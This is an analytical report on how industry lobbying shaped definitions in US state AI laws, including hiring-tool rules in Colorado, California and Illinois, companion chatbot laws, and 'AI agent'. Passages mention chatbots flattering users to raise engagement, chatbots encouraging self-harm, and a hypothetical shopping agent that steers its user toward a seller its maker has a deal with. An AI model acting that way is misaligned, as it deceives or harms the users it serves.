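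The main dispute is over how much the software must contribute to a decision before the law applies. A company that sorts applications by computer can often truthfully say that a person made the final choice, so a phrase such as "controlling factor" can determine whether the company has any duties under the law.

### A recruiter with 500 applications

Suppose a company receives 500 applications for one job and software ranks them. A recruiter opens the top ten, interviews four people and hires one. She makes the final choice herself, but nobody reads the other 490 applications.

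"Controlling factor" is the narrowest phrase. The software company Workday drafted a version of the law that applies only to a tool "specifically developed and marketed to, or specifically modified to be the controlling factor" in a consequential decision. The ranking settled the result for 490 people, but under this wording, coverage depends on how the vendor developed and sold the tool. A vendor that advertises an assistant for recruiters would probably fall outside the law, however the recruiter uses it.

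Colorado's 2024 act used the term "substantial factor". Mondaq's *The Colorado AI Policy Work Group Proposes an Updated Framework* explains that a system met this test if it assisted a decision and could alter it. The ranking met both conditions. Colorado's new law uses "materially influence" and names ranking as one way to do so.

California's rules apply to technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making, which means that a business uses the output "without human involvement". Faegre Drinker's *CPPA Approves Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology* quotes the test for involvement, which requires the reviewer to know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. The recruiter probably meets this test for the ten people whose applications she read. She doesn't meet it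 for the other 490, because she looked only at their rank.

Illinois has the widest trigger. Employers there must give notice whenever they use AI to influence or facilitate an employment decision, according to JD Supra's *Illinois Adopts AI-in-Employment Regulations*.

Now suppose the recruiter opens all 500 applications in ranked order and spends 30 seconds on each. This takes her a little over four hours.

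| How much the software must contribute | Where the phrase appears | She reads only the top ten | She reads all 500 briefly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| be the "controlling factor" | Workday's model bill and the state bills based on it | probably outside the law | outside |
| be a "substantial factor" | Colorado's 2024 act, since repealed | inside | probably inside |
| "materially influence" the decision | Colorado, from January 1, 2027 | inside | depends on the state's rules |
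| "replace or substantially replace" human decision-making | California, from January 1, 2027 | inside for the 490 | outside, if 30 seconds is enough for analysis |
| "influence or facilitate" the decision | Illinois, for employment | inside | inside |

The four hours of reading would take the company outside California's rules but leave its duties in Illinois unchanged.

### Workday's model bill

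Workday sells software for personnel and finance departments. Laufer (2024), in *Workday’s Perspective on AI Regulation at the State-Level*, told state legislators that the company's platform processed nearly one in four American job applications.

Workday had by then written its own model bill. The Record's 2024 article *How software giant Workday is driving state legislation to regulate AI* is still the fullest account of it. The Record obtained a draft marked confidential, which some legislators and their aides already had, and compared it with bills from that winter. Legislators had introduced bills with closely similar central elements in New York and Washington on January 8, Connecticut and Rhode Island on February 7, Illinois on February 8 and California on February 15. The "controlling factor" line appeared in at least six states' bills with very slight differences.

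Workday's lobbyist Chandler Morse told Maryland legislators in October 2023 that the company was in "active" discussions in at least five state capitals. He urged them to align their bills with other states' bills. No Maryland legislator had introduced such a bill when The Record published its account.

Others also spread Workday's draft between states. Workday said it had not lobbied on AI governance in Rhode Island or Illinois, yet both states had bills resembling the draft. James Maroney, a Connecticut state senator, led a large working group of legislators from many states. He had used the group to promote Connecticut's industry-friendly privacy law, which several other states copied, and he was doing the same for AI. A Workday executive presented the company's proposals to the group on March 1, 2024. Legislators had already introduced all six bills by then, so the bills did not come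 from that presentation, but the draft had evidently reached some legislators earlier.

Maroney said that Workday executives had sent him the model bill and that he had considered its ideas. His bill was still changing, but its key language matched the model almost word for word. Clyde Shavers, a representative in Washington state, said he had collaborated with Workday and other technology companies and had spoken to a California legislator whose bill Workday supported. He wanted to spare companies from "opposing or discrete legal regimes". The other legislators did not answer The Record's questions, but Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who introduced the California bill, AB 2930, quoted Morse in her press release as saying Workday was "pleased to have contributed to its development."

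In this case one company wrote the text, other companies supported it, and legislators shared it with each other. In the lobbying over SB 53, by contrast, associations sent objections to a text that a legislator had written. A Microsoft executive endorsed AB 2930 in the same press release, and executives from Microsoft and Salesforce testified beside a Workday lobbyist in Washington state. Workday had enough at stake to pay for the drafting itself, which is one of Olson's answers to free-riding, and the other companies could then support a finished bill at little cost.

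### The case for and against "controlling factor"

Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, called the line "a loophole that swallows the entire law". Critics argued that no company would admit that software controlled its hiring, and that without independent audits nobody could show that it did. Hayley Tsukayama of the Electronic Frontier Foundation said that an employer who claimed to be outside the law would not have to tell workers about the tool. The bills also gave workers no right to sue.

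Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40, was already suing Workday under existing law. He said he had been rejected for more than 100 jobs he applied for through its hiring software, and that the software was more likely to turn down Black, disabled and older applicants. Workday said the suit had no merit.

Workday defended the phrase by distinguishing decisions that AI controls from those in which "an informed human is in the loop" and is accountable for the result. It called impact assessments, in which a company examines its own system for risks, a "tried and tested tool". In slides for legislators, Laufer similarly argued that consequential decisions are made by the companies that use AI tools, not by the tools' developers. OpenAI and Microsoft had made a similar argument in Brussels about high-risk uses.

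The distinction between software that decides and software that informs a person is sensible, because a law that ignored it would give employers less reason to have anyone read applications. But Workday's wording draws the line in the wrong place. It depends on what the vendor built and marketed, while the recruiter's case depends on whether anybody looked at a given applicant. California's later test comes much closer to Workday's stated aim than Workday's own draft did.

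### What became of the model

Workday stopped endorsing AB 2930, the most prominent bill it had backed, within months. Pluribus News' *Top tech firm pulls support for Calif. AI bill* reported that the company had moved from "endorse" to "support if amended" because of changes legislators had made. Morse called it disappointing that "we can't support this bill". Whatever Workday contributed to the first version, it evidently did not control the amendments. AB 2930 did not become law.

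Meanwhile, the model kept spreading. *Model Legislation on AI in the Workplace*, a guide from the Communications Workers of America, cites an October 2024 count of "Workday bills" in at least 11 states. The union lists Colorado among them but also gives the state's 2024 act as an example of pro-worker legislation. A state can evidently have a bill of this type without enacting the wording that critics fear most.

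None of the laws and rules in the table uses "controlling factor". The Workday case therefore does not reach the fourth level on the scale of evidence, which requires a law that keeps the industry's definition almost unchanged. The case does show that a company's draft shaped the bills legislators introduced. A search for copied text, like the ones that found thousands of borrowed bills, would count all six states as successes, although the phrase did not become law in any of them.

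### California narrows its rules

California regulated automated decisions through an agency after its legislature repeatedly failed to pass a bill. An early draft from the California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA) covered technology that carried out a decision, replaced human decision-making, or served to "substantially facilitate" it. A ranking makes the recruiter's work much easier, so the early draft would probably have covered her use of it in both versions of the example. The final rules still cover technology that replaces human decision-making, but no longer cover technology that only facilitates it.

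Industry and Governor Newsom both wanted a narrower definition. Bloomberg Government's *California’s ADMT Regulations Reshape the AI Business Landscape* connects the change to concerns about the effect on the industry and reports that Newsom urged the agency to be cautious. As with SB 53, it's hard to separate the companies' influence from what the governor wanted anyway.

At least six comments objected that the revised definition was still too broad and not limited to significant decisions, but the CPPA disagreed and did not narrow it further. It also rejected the concern that removing the term "artificial intelligence" from the rules would let companies escape them by calling their software AI. The rules apply to any technology that replaces human decision-making.

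Other parts of the rules limit the definition's effect. Zweifel-Keegan explains that they apply only to businesses with more than about $28 million in revenue, with personal information on at least 100,000 consumers or households, or with most of their income from selling or sharing such information. A business must normally let people opt out of the automated process or appeal to a human reviewer, but not if it uses the tool solely to assess an applicant's ability to do the job and the tool works without unlawful discrimination. The 490 applicants might therefore receive a notice and have a right to information, but no right to a human reader.

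California's legislature has done less. Foley's *California Workplace AI* lists AB 1018, the automated-decision bill that CalChamber's coalition opposed, as inactive and SB 7, the "No Robo Bosses Act", as failed. But California employers have no general exemption from discrimination law when they use software. Since October 1, 2025, the state's Civil Rights Council has had rules on how that law applies to automated hiring tools, and employers are responsible for the results.

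*Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that Connecticut's CART Act has required employers since October 1, 2026 to disclose in mass-layoff notices whether AI played a part. Most of the dispute over Maroney's earlier bill concerned hiring rather than layoffs.

### Colorado replaces its 2024 act

Colorado passed the first broad American law on automated decisions in May 2024. The law imposed duties for any system that "makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a consequential decision" (Colorado General Assembly, 2024). It covered legal services, which the new law leaves out.

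In December 2024, BSA sent the state a marked-up copy of the act that rewrote the main definition around whether a system is intended to make a consequential decision (BSA, 2024). This resembles Workday's approach, because a vendor could say that its ranking software is meant to help a recruiter and not to make the decision.

The 2024 act never took effect as planned. Legislators moved its start from February to June 2026, and xAI then challenged it in federal court. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* reports that Attorney General Phil Weiser promised not to enforce the act while the state prepared a replacement, and that President Trump's executive order against state AI laws also complicated matters.

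Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement for the Colorado AI Act on May 14, 2026. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the new law's content to a bipartisan committee's report and notes that the law no longer requires impact assessments, a tool Workday had recommended to legislators two years earlier.

Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), software materially influences a decision if its output is a "non-de minimis" (more than trivial) factor and affects the outcome, for example by ranking, scoring or recommending. Incidental, trivial and clerical uses don't count. A draft by the Colorado AI Policy Work Group (2026) contained the same two-part test in almost the same words. The legislature therefore took the phrase from that group, and a trade association would need evidence from inside the group's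 talks to claim credit for it.

Mondaq and the law firm Ogletree consider "materially influence" harder to meet than "substantial factor", even though "non-de minimis" ordinarily means much less than "substantial". Under the 2024 act, a system only had to be capable of altering a decision, while the new law requires an actual effect on the outcome. For the 490 unread applications, the result is the same under both tests.

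The general definition depends on how a company uses the software rather than on BSA's purpose test, but something like that test applies to developers' duties. A vendor must give its customers documentation only for uses in which it marketed, configured, sold or licensed the tool to influence consequential decisions. If the recruiter had adapted a general-purpose chatbot to rank applications, her employer could have duties while the chatbot's developer had none. Developers also gained an exclusion for chatbots that they don't market for such decisions, if a usage policy forbids using the chatbots to make them.

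### How small is "de minimis"?

The act lets the attorney general clarify "materially influence" by regulation, so lobbying shifted to the rulemaking as soon as the governor signed the act. In July, CCIA (2026) asked the state to raise the threshold, which it called "significantly lower" than California's. It wanted a presumption that the act does not cover general-purpose tools when a person keeps full authority over the decision. It also proposed a test of whether the outcome would have been the same in most cases without the software.

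CCIA conceded that some software clearly has a material influence on decisions, giving the example of software that ranks job applicants for an employer that interviews only the top-ranked ones. The dispute is therefore mainly about cases where a recruiter reads every application.

In August, the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offered two definitions of a de minimis factor. Under Standard 1, it is a factor with only a "trifling, trivial, or incidental impact" on the outcome. Under Standard 2, it is any factor that is "not a substantial factor", and software may count as de minimis if other information played a significantly larger role. Standard 2 reuses the term "substantial factor" from the repealed act, but without that act's loose definition.

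Both options presume material influence if the output concerns the individual, the decision-maker reviews it or uses it to screen what she sees, and the decision is consistent with it. Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* notes that a recruiter who hires from the top of a ranked list would trigger the presumption.

A company can rebut it. Suppose the recruiter reads all 500 applications, and the person ranked 300th complains about his rejection. Under Standard 2, the company would have to show that she had the authority and knowledge to decide for herself and had independently reviewed substantial information that supported the rejection. Spending thirty seconds on his CV might or might not be enough. Under Standard 1, stronger evidence would be that she recorded her judgment before she saw the ranking, but this would be difficult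 to show because she read the applications in ranked order. Byte Back (2026), a law blog, likewise concluded that companies could stay outside the act more easily under Standard 2.

Crenshaw (2026), in *Comment on Colorado ADMT*, objected to Standard 1 in September on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, and the interim draft of October 6 adopted Standard 2. The Chamber asked for the change and got it, which is the first level on the scale of evidence. This does not show that the Chamber in particular made the difference, because the department had written both options itself and companies had been asking for a higher threshold since the summer. It is also much easier for an agency to adopt an option it has already drafted than to grant a new request.

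The Chamber's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) then urged the state to go further and drop the "consistent with the outcome" part of the presumption because it "conflates correlation with causation". The objection has some merit. If the software and a careful recruiter agreed about 475 of the 500 applicants, the presumption would apply to all 475, even if she had given the ranking no weight. But the employer holds the records of what she read, and a rejected applicant has no way to find out. Without that part of the presumption, the attorney general would have to prove the recruiter's reasoning from the employer's own files.

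The Chamber also wanted the rules to exclude tools that apply fixed human criteria, such as a minimum score. This exclusion is reasonable for a requirement that every applicant hold a driving licence. But it would leave a serious gap if an employer could describe "interview the top ten" as a fixed criterion, because the software would still choose the ten people.

Technology, banking and other business groups pressed the attorney general for changes at the October 26 hearing, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. Consumer groups wanted stronger rules. Kara Williams of the privacy group EPIC testified that many of the draft rules would let companies continue to avoid responsibility.

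The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, the same day as California's rules, though xAI's lawsuit could delay it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). A company in the recruiter's position would then have to tell each of the 490 rejected applicants within 30 days what part the software played. Applicants could ask for a human to reconsider the decision, but the company would have to agree only "to the extent commercially reasonable", a phrase that the attorney general's rules may also have to define.

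## "Companion chatbot" and other covered AI services

Laws on automated decisions apply when a company uses software for certain kinds of decisions. Other laws impose duties on particular AI services that companies offer to the public, whatever people use them for. The main example of such a covered AI service so far is the companion chatbot, a program that people talk to as they would to a friend, partner or confidant.

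Replika and Character.AI market their chatbots as companions. ChatGPT and Gemini are general-purpose assistants that people use for homework, recipes and work emails, but some users become deeply attached to them. Trade associations spent 2025 trying to keep such assistants out of California's definition of a companion chatbot. They failed, but won many other concessions.

### Four ways to pick out a service

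A legislature can identify companion chatbots by what the developer designed them to do, by how the company markets them, or by what they can do and how people will foreseeably use them. It can also cover nearly every chatbot and list exclusions.

A marketing test is the easiest to check but also the easiest to avoid, because a company can change its advertising without changing the product. Workday's draft on hiring tools had this weakness. A design test depends on the developer's intentions or on a list of features that the developer can switch off. A capability test covers products that nobody intended as companions, but makers of ordinary products may be unsure whether it applies to them. An exclusion list gives every industry a reason to lobby for its own exclusion.

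California's SB 243, which Governor Newsom signed on October 13, 2025, defines a companion chatbot through a capability test and exclusions. The term covers AI systems that people talk to in ordinary language, that adapt their human-like replies to the user, and that are "capable of meeting a user's social needs", for example by showing "anthropomorphic features" (human-seeming traits) and being able to "sustain a relationship across multiple interactions".

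New York had passed its own law in May 2025 as part of the state budget. *New York Senate Bill S3008C* uses a design test, defining an AI companion as a system "designed to simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship with a user" by remembering earlier conversations to personalise later ones, asking unprompted questions about the user's emotions, and keeping up a dialogue on personal matters. The word "and" joins the three features, so a product that lacks any one of them is not an AI companion. An earlier bill in the New York State Assembly was broader. It covered systems that simulate "social human interaction" by asking questions and giving advice, among other things, and did not require a sustained relationship.

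In 2026 New York added a second law, for users under 18, with a much wider definition. The New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026) covers any generative AI system with a natural-language interface that provides "ongoing, adaptive responses to user inputs", with a few exclusions.

Four invented products show how far apart these definitions are:

- a general assistant that a 16-year-old talks to every night about her parents' divorce;
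- an innkeeper in a role-playing game, who runs on a language model and remembers each player;
- a shoe shop's support bot;
- a smart speaker that runs on a language model.

| Product | SB 243, July 2025 draft | SB 243 as enacted | New York, 2025 | New York, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General assistant | inside | inside | probably outside | inside |
| Game character | probably inside | normally outside | depends on its features | inside |
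| Support bot | outside | outside | outside | outside only if it cannot discuss other topics |
| Smart speaker | probably inside | normally outside | probably outside | inside |

The general assistant is the hardest case. Its memory and its nightly conversations with the girl satisfy two of New York's three 2025 conditions. But if it never raises her feelings unprompted, it does not meet the third, however much she depends on it. Its developer can also say it designed the assistant for work and study. In California, neither the missing condition nor the intended use matters if the assistant is capable of meeting her social needs.

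The 2025 laws exempt a bot that a business uses only for customer service. New York's 2026 law narrows that exemption by also requiring that the bot be unable to respond on other subjects. A shoe shop's support bot would not qualify under that law if it were built on a general model and would discuss a customer's divorce.

*N.Y. General Business Law Section 1539* also modifies New York's 2025 definition of "AI companion." It borrows the term but excludes characters that operate exclusively within a game, which suggests that the original definition covers at least some game characters.

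### What TechNet asked for in 2025

In July 2025, SB 243's definition excluded only customer-service bots. TechNet wrote to an Assembly committee on behalf of a coalition that included CalChamber and CCIA. The coalition's main complaint was that the definition was "still overbroad" because it included general-purpose models, which the coalition considered far less likely to make people think they were talking to a human. The coalition also asked what "social needs" meant and whether a program that conducts mock job interviews would meet them.

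The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2025) answered both points. The committee's staff took "social needs" from the psychologist Abraham Maslow, who used it for the need to belong, which friends, partners and family usually satisfy. A mock interview would not normally amount to such a relationship. On general-purpose models, the staff replied that the bill concerned emotional dependence, and that users can become dependent on a program they know is a machine. They cited a woman who had fallen in love with ChatGPT, and a ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew after four days because it made the chatbot too flattering.

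The staff made the stronger argument on coverage, because TechNet's point about confusion did not address dependence. But the coalition was right that the definition leaves developers unsure what it covers. The staff wrote that the bill covers a chatbot if somebody designs or uses it in a way that begins to fulfil emotional needs. Under that reading, the mock-interview program could become a companion chatbot, even if its developer changed nothing, because a lonely user kept coming back to it.

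The enacted law kept the core of the definition and lost many of the duties.

| Coalition's request, July 2025 | Result in the enacted law |
| --- | --- |
| leave out general-purpose assistants | refused |
| clarify "social needs" and "sustain a relationship" | refused; the words stayed |
| do not make general assistants keep reminding people that they are AI | mostly granted; one notice where a reasonable person would be misled, and reminders every three hours only for users known to be minors |
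| drop outside audits | granted |
| drop yearly reports on suicidal users | refused, but the reports start only in July 2027 |
| let only the Attorney General sue | refused; injured people can claim at least $1,000 per violation |

Lawmakers also added exemptions for video game characters and standalone voice-activated devices, which the coalition's July letter had not requested. They removed a duty to stop chatbots from offering rewards at unpredictable intervals, a technique that keeps people coming back. One change made the bill stricter. The enacted law requires reasonable measures to keep chatbots from producing sexually explicit images for known minors, while the July draft had no rule on sexual content.

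TechNet told the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection in 2026 that legislators had dropped the audits "following industry engagement", according to the committee's *Companion chatbots* (2026), an analysis of a later bill. A lobby group's account of its own success is weak evidence. SB 53 lost its audits in the same summer as this bill, and Newsom's staff worked on the last amendments to both, so the governor's office may have disliked audits regardless of who asked for their removal. This is a first-level case on the scale of evidence.

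### Two associations accept the bill and two do not

A second bill, AB 1064 by Assembly Member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would have barred companies from offering companion chatbots to children unless the chatbots were "not foreseeably capable" of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm or engaging in sexual exchanges. All four main technology groups opposed it. *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills* (Lima-Strong, 2025) reports, based on lobbying records and letters to the governor, that the groups disagreed about SB 243.

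| Group | Lobbying in California, first half of 2025 | Online advertisements | Final position on SB 243 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TechNet | nearly $200,000 | about $10,000 | opposed |
| Chamber of Progress | nearly $200,000 | none reported | accepted it |
| CCIA | $60,000 | none reported | accepted it |
| American Innovators Network | $40,000 | more than $50,000 | opposed |
| Common Sense Media | more than $94,000 | none reported | withdrew its support |
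| Tech Oversight California | $1,500 | none reported | withdrew its support |

The four industry groups spent nearly $500,000 on lobbying, about five times as much as the two child-safety groups. These totals cover every bill the groups worked on and don't separate out spending on any one definition. They also leave out July to September, when lobbying probably peaked. Bauer-Kahan said she had never seen an opponent hire new lobbyists at the last minute to fight her.

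Chamber of Progress and CCIA came to accept SB 243 after amendments reduced its requirements. Adam Kovacevich, who runs Chamber of Progress, called it "practical, targeted, and workable" in an op-ed that also attacked AB 1064, arguing that its definition of a companion would fit almost any AI tool. SB 243's definition also covered general-purpose assistants, so breadth alone cannot explain why he accepted one bill and fought the other. The difference was what each bill required of the companies it covered. SB 243 required the developer of a general assistant to post notices and follow a suicide-prevention protocol, and the committee's staff had noted that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already referred people in crisis to sources of help. Under AB 1064, the developer might have had to bar everyone under 18.

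TechNet conceded that SB 243 had "clearer rules" but still had "concerns with its approach". The American Innovators Network asked for vetoes of both bills because smaller companies could not easily absorb the lawsuits. This fits the theory that an industry divides when a cost affects some members more than others. The theory explains the Network's position better than TechNet's, since TechNet's members include Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic.

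The split was also narrower than it appears in the table, because large companies had ties to both sides. Google and Amazon fund Chamber of Progress and have executives on a TechNet council. Two associations could support the milder bill as an alternative to the stricter one while a third kept pressing for less regulation. This would suit a company that belonged to all three, but there is no evidence that anyone planned it.

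SB 243's author, Senator Steve Padilla, lost the support of child-safety groups by making the bill acceptable to the industry. The Tech Oversight Project, Common Sense Media and the California branch of the American Academy of Pediatrics withdrew their backing days before the final votes. Mothers Against Media Addiction dropped its support too. The Tech Oversight Project objected to "industry-friendly exemptions" for games and smart speakers, the delayed duties and the removal of the audits. The pediatricians feared that parents would wrongly think their children were safe, and that other states would copy the weakened text. Padilla answered that he too wanted the strongest protections, but that "you need the governor to sign it".

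### The veto of AB 1064

AB 1064 also changed before it passed. CCIA and its allies thanked a Senate committee for improving the text in August. In September CCIA's Megan Stokes called the recent amendments to both bills "drastic", according to Daily Journal's *Tech groups ask Newsom to veto child chatbot restriction bills* (2025). CCIA still asked for a veto, objecting to treating a 17-year-old like a small child, to private lawsuits, and to a rule against chatbots that put "validation of the user's beliefs" ahead of accuracy, which it considered subjective.

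On the day he signed SB 243, Newsom vetoed AB 1064, writing that its broad restrictions could "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors using companion chatbots. Lima-Strong's *Newsom Sides with Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff* (2025) notes that this echoed arguments TechNet, CCIA and Chamber of Progress had made in letters, op-eds and advertisements. Bauer-Kahan accused the governor of siding with "Big Tech" over bereaved families.

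The governor's objection was sound as a reading of the text. If a general assistant encourages self-harm in one conversation out of ten million, and children hold five million conversations with it every day, its developer can foresee a harmful conversation about every two days. On a strict reading, the assistant is "foreseeably capable" of that harm, and the developer could not offer it to children. A duty to take reasonable precautions would have avoided this result, but it would have been weaker. Supporters of AB 1064 could reply that companies should fix such a product before giving it to children.

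The veto is a clear success for joint lobbying in that the associations asked for it and got it. The governor's reasons were close to theirs, but he also had his own doubts about bans. He promised to work on a new bill in 2026.

### California in 2026

Common Sense Media, which had sponsored AB 1064, then joined OpenAI in proposing a ballot measure on chatbots and children that covered age checks, risk assessments and audits. Other child-safety and civil society groups objected that a company was writing its own rules, and Children Now, an advocacy group, complained of "numerous loopholes". OpenAI and Common Sense Media put the measure on hold, and legislators used it as a starting point for the bills SB 1119 and AB 2023.

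A third bill, SB 300, kept SB 243's definition but tightened one duty. Companies would have to prevent sexually explicit output for known minors instead of taking "reasonable measures" to prevent it. *Companion chatbots* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of SB 300, quotes a joint letter from TechNet, CalChamber and CCIA. The associations argued that a single failure could make a company liable even if it had taken every precaution, and that it was too early to amend a law that nobody had yet enforced. CCIA had accepted SB 243 as the reasonable alternative less than a year before, and was now defending it against a change proposed by the senator who wrote it. The Senate had passed SB 300 by 38 votes to 0 before the Assembly committee heard it on July 1.

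SB 1119 mattered more. The version the same committee considered that day used SB 243's definition but attached much heavier duties to it. A company would have to assess the risks to children, limit a child to one hour per conversation and two hours a day unless a parent changed the setting, and undergo yearly outside audits. The bill also added exclusions for universities that offer a chatbot only in educational settings and employers that offer one only to staff.

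The associations no longer asked for the exclusion of general-purpose assistants, at least in the requests that the committee set out. TechNet instead used the breadth of the definition as an argument for lighter duties, since the rules had to suit a 17-year-old who uses a general assistant for school as well as a child with an artificial friend. CalChamber's coalition wanted changes to other terms:

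- It called severe psychological harm to "a reasonable child" nearly impossible to interpret, because children differ so much.
- It called the definition of "excessively sycophantic" subjective and asked for a ban on specific, identifiable conduct.
- It wanted the legislature, not the Attorney General, to settle what audits are for.

The sycophancy definition is narrower than the complaint makes it sound. It applies only when a chatbot validates what the user wants with the main purpose or effect of increasing engagement, and does so to a degree likely to undermine the user's own judgment. It would not cover a tutor that praises a good essay. But a developer would still have to predict which flattering replies undermine judgment, so the request for concrete rules was reasonable.

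Newsom signed SB 1119 on September 10, 2026. The law is named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. It sets time limits for minors and requires companies to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*). It also provides for outside audits (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). The industry's best-documented gain from 2025 had lasted less than a year. The act also amended the section of SB 243 that contains the duty SB 300 set out to tighten (California Legislature, 2026, *Companion chatbots*).

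OpenAI supported the law, although TechNet, an association it belongs to, had opposed the bill unless legislators amended it. OpenAI had already endorsed audits in its ballot measure, which undercut TechNet's argument that audits were unworkable. It had also announced its own parental controls in September 2025, including alerts when a teenager seems to be in acute distress. Like Anthropic with SB 53, it could support a law that required part of what it already did. The Raine family's lawsuit against OpenAI gave it a more pressing reason to support a children's safety law.

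CCIA and Chamber of Progress accepted SB 243's definition when the duties attached to it were light, which made it easier for legislators to reuse the definition in a law with heavier duties. TechNet refused to accept it, which looks more far-sighted now but did not prevent the reuse.

### New York's second law

New York's definition has stayed broad since the bill's January text, the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), which called the covered service an "advanced chatbot". The version that Governor Hochul signed on October 28 renamed it a "covered AI companion" but kept the same description. LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* confirms which version she signed.

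The Business Council of New York State, a general business group, opposed an earlier version of the bill. Its *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* argued that the definition covered homework tools, coding assistants and shopping bots, none of which posed the dangers of a companion chatbot. The group preferred the 2025 design test.

| The Business Council's objection | Signed version |
| --- | --- |
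| the definition covers nearly every chatbot | unchanged |
| no exemption for educational tools | none added |
| chatbots could not say "I", "my" or "me" | ban removed |
| developers answer for services that others run | developers no longer named |
| injured people can sue | only the Attorney General can |
| personal information expires after 12 hours | kept |
| the Attorney General can add unsafe features | kept |

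The legislature removed the bill's hardest-to-defend duties and penalties but did not change which services it covered, as California's legislature had done with SB 243. The Council wanted the whole bill to fail and said amendments could not save it, and legislators would have removed the ban on "I" on common sense alone, so these changes are first-level evidence at most.

Some changes were unfavorable to businesses. The January text prohibited flattery that took priority over the user's safety, while the signed text prohibits all flattery and sycophancy. The signed text also added a condition to the exclusion for customer-service bots, which must now be unable to discuss other subjects. A new exclusion for research and technical assistance has the same condition, so it doesn't cover general assistants.

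The twelve "unsafe" features include output suggesting that the system is a fictional character with human emotions. A game innkeeper who says he misses his late wife would have this feature, so the company could offer the character only to adults and would have to check ages by a method the law permits, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. California had exempted game characters a year earlier, but New York's definition does not exempt the innkeeper. The state's Attorney General could soften this result through regulations or choose not to enforce the law in such cases.

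Jim Steyer of Common Sense Media called the New York law "the strongest kids' AI safety bill in the country". Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told Levy that several of the law's categories are broad or undefined, making it hard to tell where ordinary conversation ends and prohibited behaviour begins. Both may be right. New York listed specific conduct, as CalChamber's coalition had asked California to do, but a list can be as vague as a general standard if its entries are undefined.

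### Congress and the courts

Congress held a hearing in September 2025 with parents whose children had died, and the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Google, to describe their safety practices. Levy noted that Congress had done little to regulate AI by late October 2026. The FRONTIER Act's preemption clause would not override these definitions, because it leaves states free to protect children.

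Eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026 under ordinary consumer protection law, which applies whether or not ChatGPT is a "companion". So a company that falls outside a chatbot law's narrow definition avoids that law's duties but can still face other claims about the same harm.

The First Amendment is a more serious threat to broad definitions. The American Innovators Network warned that California's sycophancy rule might violate it, and CCIA and NetChoice have previously sued over laws they failed to stop. The Assembly committee's staff answered that a program's output is not protected speech when no human chose the message. In a Florida case over a 14-year-old's death, Character.AI sought dismissal on free-speech grounds. The judge refused, but the parties settled before a higher court could rule.

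### A prediction for "covered AI services"

Most American laws on chatbots and children enacted in 2027 and 2028 will probably define the service by what it can do, with exclusions for narrow products such as support bots and workplace tools. They will cover general-purpose assistants. Several of the best-known deaths involve ChatGPT, and a legislator would struggle to justify exempting the program Adam Raine used from a law named after him. The associations had stopped asking for that exemption in Sacramento by 2026, and the largest developer of such an assistant supported a law that covers it. Gluck told Levy that other states could model their laws on California's or New York's after their legislatures return in 2027.

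Joint lobbying will probably succeed more often when it targets exclusions for particular products or the duties themselves, such as audits, time limits and the right to sue. Game companies have the clearest case for a new exclusion in New York.

New York's 2025 law is the main reason for doubt, because it shows that a legislature can choose a design test that excludes most general assistants. If a court struck down a broad definition, other states could move towards that model. The prediction will be wrong if most states that pass their first law of this kind in 2027 or 2028 exclude general-purpose assistants, either by name or by covering only products that companies design or market as companions. An amendment removing those assistants from California's definition would be even stronger evidence against it, because the associations sought that exclusion there and failed to get it.

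## "AI agent" in laws now being written

Unlike a companion chatbot, which only talks to its user, an AI agent takes a series of steps towards a goal with little human involvement, using tools such as a browser, a payment account or a code editor. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025), which tracked 210 state bills, listed agents among the issues that states would face in 2026. Few legislatures have tried to define the term since, so most of the lobbying over it is probably still to come.

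### Two meanings of "agent"

In law, an agent is a person who acts for somebody else, called the principal. Both must agree to the arrangement, the principal keeps control, and the agent owes the principal loyalty. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives the example of asking someone to send a document overnight for up to $100. Your instructions imply that she may choose either a $95 courier or a $75 one, but if she spends $150, she owes you the extra $50.

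Computer scientists call almost anything an agent if it acts on its surroundings in pursuit of an objective. This definition doesn't require the software to have an agreement with its user or to be loyal to them, and nobody can make the software pay for a loss it causes. Suppose you ask a shopping agent for an item under $500, and it finds one at $425 and another at $450. If its maker has a deal with the seller of the $450 item, the agent may buy that one, and you may never learn about the cheaper offer. A human agent who did this would have breached the duty of loyalty.

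The legal sense of "agent" can matter even in a case about software. In July 2024 a federal judge let Derek Mobley, who is suing Workday over its hiring software, argue that the company itself had acted as the employers' agent, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026).

It is still unclear when software can commit its user to a contract. Anthropic warned investors in the registration statement for its share offering that it is uncertain whether an AI agent's actions "could be deemed to create binding legal obligations" for the user or the company that deploys it.

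### Where the law stands

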